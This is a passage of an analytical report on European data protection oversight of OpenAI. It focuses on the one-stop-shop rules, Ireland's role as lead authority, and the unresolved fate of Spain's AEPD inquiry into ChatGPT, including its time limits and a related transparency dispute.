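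Unlike the Meta case, the AEPD's own inquiry into OpenAI had no complainant to keep informed and began before OpenAI had a lead authority.

### Where OpenAI makes its decisions

noyb directed its complaint at OpenAI OpCo, the American company, as well as asking Austria not to apply the one-stop-shop. Its position implies that the Irish subsidiary is a formality and that the real controller is in California. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher whose own complaint led to a Polish investigation in September 2023, made this argument to ITPro when OpenAI announced the move. He said that a local office would help OpenAI deal with European regulators, but that the American headquarters "is making the actual substantial decisions about the designs".

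The French authority had asked the EDPB whether a company's European headquarters automatically counts as its main establishment. Two days before OpenAI's switch, the EDPB answered that it does not, in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). The headquarters counts only if it takes the decisions on why and how to process the data and has the power to put them into effect. If a company takes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment in the EU, and any national authority can act against it.

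The board relied partly on the GDPR's drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal would have allowed a company to have a main establishment in the EU even if it took no decisions about the data there, but legislators removed that provision. The board also reasoned that a lead authority should be close to the people who can answer its questions and change the processing, so having one is of little use if those people are on another continent.

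The company has to prove where it makes its decisions, for example with its processing records and privacy policy. National authorities can ask for more information and reject the company's claim. The board added that the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping", meaning a company cannot simply pick the regulator it prefers.

All of this appears to support noyb, but the opinion interprets only the definition of a main establishment, which applies to companies with establishments in more than one member state. The board expressly left aside companies with a single establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had told the Garante that its Irish subsidiary was its only one. Article 56(1) gives the lead to the authority of the "single establishment" regardless of where the company takes its decisions.

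Therefore, even if noyb had shown that OpenAI makes the decisions in California, the case might have stayed in Ireland. The American company could be the true controller, but the Irish subsidiary could still be its only establishment in the EU. noyb would probably have to show that the Dublin office did no real work, or that OpenAI's processing was unrelated to the office's activities, which is harder to argue when an office has staff than when it is only a mailing address.

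A company with one European office gets a lead authority more easily than a company with two, which is odd. The objection to Ireland's role is stronger if OpenAI has establishments in other member states, because it would then have to prove that its Dublin office makes the relevant decisions. In practice, the Dutch, Austrian and Italian authorities all accepted Ireland's role and sent it files.

There is also a good case for having one lead authority, wherever OpenAI writes its code. Privacy World's *EDPB versus Ireland* (2024) lists the usual aims: consistent application of the law, legal certainty, a single decision and less administrative work for companies. OpenAI's experience illustrates the administrative work. It told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and had to answer questions from many data protection authorities within a very short time.

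Users can also benefit, because a remedy agreed with a lead authority can apply across Europe, whereas the Yoti age checks covered only Italy.

The drawback is that everyone then depends on one authority's speed and priorities. According to ITPro, the DPC is widely seen as slow and too lenient with large technology companies. Its fines, which totalled €4.04 billion by the end of 2025, are hard to reconcile with the claim that it is too lenient. The complaints against OpenAI give more support to the claim that it is slow.

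### How Ireland supervises OpenAI

The DPC had not announced an own-initiative inquiry into OpenAI by the time it published its 2025 annual report on 30 June 2026. Such an inquiry is the formal route to a finding of infringement and a fine. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* says the DPC had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, but describes the DPC's dealings with OpenAI as "regulatory engagement", the same term it uses for Meta and LinkedIn. One of the 87 could concern OpenAI, but that seems unlikely because the DPC has publicised its inquiries into comparable AI products.

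Ireland's Data Protection Commission has opened two inquiries into X over the Grok chatbot. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* covers the first, into the use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI models. On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the second, into the apparent creation and publication of sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent.

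The DPC has preferred to intervene with OpenAI before a product comes out. It reviewed OpenAI's data protection impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration before ChatGPT Agent, a version that can carry out tasks for the user, launched in Europe in July 2025. It also secured clearer information for users before the launch, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

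This approach can protect people sooner than an investigation that begins after the launch and takes years, as Italy's did. But engagement does not settle the legal questions. The DPC got Meta and LinkedIn to change how they train AI on Europeans' data, yet it has not approved either company's processing or found it compliant, as McCann FitzGerald points out.

Complaints also tend to end without a ruling. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 and reached 163 amicable resolutions through the Article 60 procedure. The questions about legitimate interests and accuracy that the Garante sent to the DPC in December 2024 are difficult to settle amicably, because they concern everyone whose data OpenAI uses rather than one person's request.

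## What the public record shows of the Spanish file

No outcome of the AEPD's own inquiry into OpenAI is publicly known. The most informative official document about it since the announcement is a July 2024 ruling in an access-to-information dispute, in which the agency said twice that its work was still going on.

### The transparency dispute

On 15 January 2024 an association called Apedanica asked the AEPD, under Spain's transparency law, which officials were responsible for handling the association's complaints about OpenAI, and how far the agency had got with everything relating to ChatGPT or OpenAI. The agency extended its deadline by a month and answered on 6 March. It said that its other actions on ChatGPT and OpenAI were "en curso" (ongoing) and that Apedanica was not a party to them. It also supplied a link for the available information, which led to the press release of April 2023.

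By then Ireland had been OpenAI's lead authority for about three weeks. Evidently the AEPD either did not think this had ended its own work or had not yet decided how to respond to the change.

Apedanica took the matter to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, the national transparency council, which hears complaints about how public bodies answer such requests. The council's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024) quotes both sides at length. Apedanica objected that, a year after announcing its inquiry, the agency was offering only "vaguedades evasivas" (evasive generalities) on a critical matter. It said that Google experts had found weaknesses in ChatGPT that affected privacy. It had also counted 39 entries for OpenAI licences on the government's procurement platform, and alleged that public bodies were using ChatGPT without any control. It suspected the AEPD's own staff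 of using ChatGPT to write decisions, because it found them formulaic and full of serious errors.

The council received the agency's reply on 29 July. The AEPD said it had given Apedanica the link to "la única información disponible" (the only information available), because the actions were ongoing and had to follow their own procedure. It called the suspicion about ChatGPT entirely gratuitous, noted that Apedanica had given no example of an error, and said it had no application that used the technology to draft decisions.

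Two days later the council dismissed the complaint. It found that the agency had answered the request in full, and said it could not consider Apedanica's opinions of the agency's work.

Apedanica had a point, since the word "ongoing" was the only information in the answer that wasn't already in the press release. The ruling also supports that word less than it might seem to, because the council had asked for the file on the access request, not the inspectors' file on OpenAI, and so relied on the agency's statement that the inquiry was still open. The July statement is weaker evidence than the March one, because the agency was defending its earlier answer and largely repeated it.

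### File EXP202304409

The file numbered EXP202304409 in the ruling came from two complaints by Apedanica, according to the agency, which confirmed receiving them on 5 April 2023 and 21 January 2024. The agency told the association that the complaints would have no effect because they did not meet the requirements of its official complaint form. Neither led to an investigation. A reader could easily take the file number for that of the OpenAI inquiry, but the agency's answer covered "the rest" of its actions on OpenAI separately, and nothing in the ruling connects them to this file.

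The agency's explanation cannot be quite right, because it cited a form that it had approved on 29 June 2023, almost three months after it acknowledged the first complaint. The mistake does not change the fact that the agency denied that Apedanica had prompted it to open any investigation.

The first acknowledgement came eight days before the AEPD announced its inquiry, so Apedanica's complaint could have helped draw the agency's attention to ChatGPT. But Italy had just restricted the service, which is enough to explain the agency's interest.

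### How long preliminary actions can last

Article 67 of Organic Law 3/2018 sets a time limit on preliminary investigative actions. When the agency acts on its own initiative, the period begins on the day it decides to open them. The actions lapse unless the agency decides to start a sanctioning procedure and notifies the company before the period ends.

The AEPD applied a twelve-month limit to a complaint that it had admitted on 10 February 2023 and an eighteen-month limit to actions that it opened on 24 July. The limit seems to depend on when a file was opened, because the agency still used the shorter one for the February case when it declared the lapse a year or more later. These decisions do not show which limit applied to a file opened in April, between those dates.

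If the AEPD opened the OpenAI file on 13 April 2023, the day of the announcement, the actions would have expired on 13 April 2024 under the shorter limit and on 13 October 2024 under the longer one. These dates are illustrative because the agency did not publish the formal opening date, which may have been a few days earlier, and any suspension of the time limit would make both dates later.

The agency's answer of 6 March 2024 is consistent with either limit. Its July statement is harder to reconcile with the shorter one, under which the original actions would already have lapsed. If the shorter limit applied, either the period had been suspended for a time, the agency had opened new actions or a sanctioning procedure, or it was repeating its March answer without checking.

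### What happens after a lapse

The closest published parallel to the OpenAI inquiry concerns OnlyFans, a platform best known for sexual content. Thirty-two teachers had asked the public prosecutor's office to act on the risks that online platforms pose to children, and the office reported OnlyFans' operator, Fenix International, to the AEPD. The agency opened preliminary actions on its own initiative to examine age controls and consent, among other things, but had not finished them eighteen months later. The AEPD's *Resolución de caducidad de actuaciones* on Fenix declares the actions lapsed, opens new ones and transfers the existing documents to them.

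It could do this because a lapse ends the actions but not the agency's power to punish the infringement. The Audiencia Nacional held in 2013 that the AEPD may investigate the same facts again if the limitation period for the infringement has not expired. Lapsed proceedings do not interrupt that period, so the agency cannot gain unlimited time by starting again.

The agency attributed the delay in the OnlyFans case to the "enormous complexity" of the investigation and the volume of documents. It used almost the same words in its *Resolución de caducidad de actuaciones* on Napptive Solutions, the case from February 2023. That case began when someone in France complained that a Spanish company had sent them a marketing email without first telling them it had collected their contact details. The agency reopened this case too, adding that new lines of investigation had appeared. Since an inquiry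 into a marketing email took more than twelve months, one into how OpenAI trained its models could easily have taken that long too.

The AEPD does not always open a new investigation when one lapses. In August 2023 it admitted a case about a young man who had entered a secondary school without permission, filmed the pupils and posted the video on TikTok. The *Resolución de caducidad de actuaciones* in that case declares that the investigation lapsed after eighteen months, but it orders no new one and does not explain why the AEPD treated this case differently.

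If the agency had reopened the OpenAI inquiry as soon as it lapsed, and the new inquiry had another eighteen months to run, it would have expired in October 2025 or April 2026, depending on the original time limit. Unless that period had been suspended, the agency would have had to start a sanctioning procedure by then or let the case lapse again.

### The agency's annual reports

In its annual reports, the AEPD says more about its work on ChatGPT with other authorities than about its own inquiry. It describes the EDPB's ChatGPT task force as a substitute for the one-stop-shop. According to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2024*, the task force met regularly that year to exchange information and harmonise the decisions national authorities would take. Its coordinating role ended in late 2024 because the one-stop-shop had become available, but the group was to continue temporarily for cases that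 were still open.

At least one authority apparently still had an open case on ChatGPT at the end of 2024. The Spanish agency does not say whether its own case was still open. The chapter on European cooperation in the following year's report has no section on the task force.

The reports also cover the coordinated action by the Ibero-American Network of Data Protection Authorities. The network's members met on 27 April 2023, at the initiative of its presidency and secretariat, and agreed to cooperate on ChatGPT, each within its national powers. The AEPD calls this the first coordinated investigation in the network's history under its 2021–2025 strategic plan. Later that year the network set up a working group on ChatGPT, alongside groups on Worldcoin, brain data, and digital violence and health. It planned to approve documents with the groups' results in May 2024.

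In April 2024 representatives of ten countries met in Lima and discussed the state of the investigations into AI developers. The agency's account of the May meeting in Cartagena de Indias, Colombia, records a call for balanced regulation of AI but no finding about ChatGPT. By 2025 the network had a working group on generative AI and no longer listed one on ChatGPT. The members had probably widened the group's subject, perhaps because ChatGPT now had many competitors. The action shows that the AEPD kept working on the subject after April 2023, but not what its inspectors learned from OpenAI.

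### What may have become of the inquiry

Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the inquiry as "under deliberation". That status dates from the day of the announcement, so it probably reflects a lack of news more than any knowledge of the file.

The AEPD may have continued investigating OpenAI's conduct from before 15 February 2024, as the Garante did in Italy. The AEPD's statements of March and July 2024 are consistent with this. But more than two years have passed since then without a published decision, and a fine against OpenAI would almost certainly have been reported. The Rome court's ruling of March 2026 would also have given the agency a reason to hesitate.

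The AEPD may have passed the file to Ireland. The Rome court noted that other authorities had done so, and the AEPD sent Ireland the complaint about Meta's AI training. A transfer would also explain the silence, since there was no complainant to inform. The July 2024 statement is harder to reconcile with a transfer, because it came more than five months after Ireland took the lead. However, the agency could have transferred the file later, or handed over only the part that concerned continuing conduct.

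The agency may have closed the inquiry because OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It did this with the bike-sharing companies, and OpenAI had made changes soon after the Italian order. But those changes would not have resolved whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on scraped text, so closing the whole file because of them would have been lenient.

The actions may instead have lapsed, with or without a new investigation, and the time limits make this quite plausible. When its actions on OnlyFans lapsed, the agency published the decision with the company's name. One might have expected it to do the same for OpenAI, but no such decision has been found.

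A transfer to Ireland seems the most likely outcome, mainly because it fits what other authorities did and would leave the fewest public traces. This is an inference from the agency's practice, and more than one of the possibilities could have happened. For example, the original actions could have lapsed before the agency sent their documents to Dublin.

### The agency's approach to AI by 2026

The AEPD has turned its attention to newer systems. Its *Memoria anual 2025*, published in 2026, names "agentic" AI, which can carry out tasks for people, as one of the main short-term challenges for Europe's data protection authorities. The agency is concerned that AI systems can build profiles of people, infer sensitive information about them and make automated decisions with significant effects. It wants authorities to identify such risks before they cause harm, and says authorities will need more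 technical expertise to audit the systems.

The agency also says it must concentrate its limited resources on the cases that affect people most. Complaints were still rising in 2025, and it began the year with a budget of 18.75 million euros carried over from 2023. It considers the one-stop-shop an important advance but finds it too slow and inconsistent. Even so, an authority short of staff would have little reason to run its own case against OpenAI while Ireland supervises the company.

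In 2025 the AEPD adopted a policy for its own use of generative AI, under the principle of "IA first", and bought licences for its staff. It began testing whether AI could help with automated supervision, particularly in areas where it might open inspections on its own initiative. It has also started buying servers to run medium- and high-risk uses on its own premises, especially in the inspection department, which handles investigations such as the one into OpenAI.
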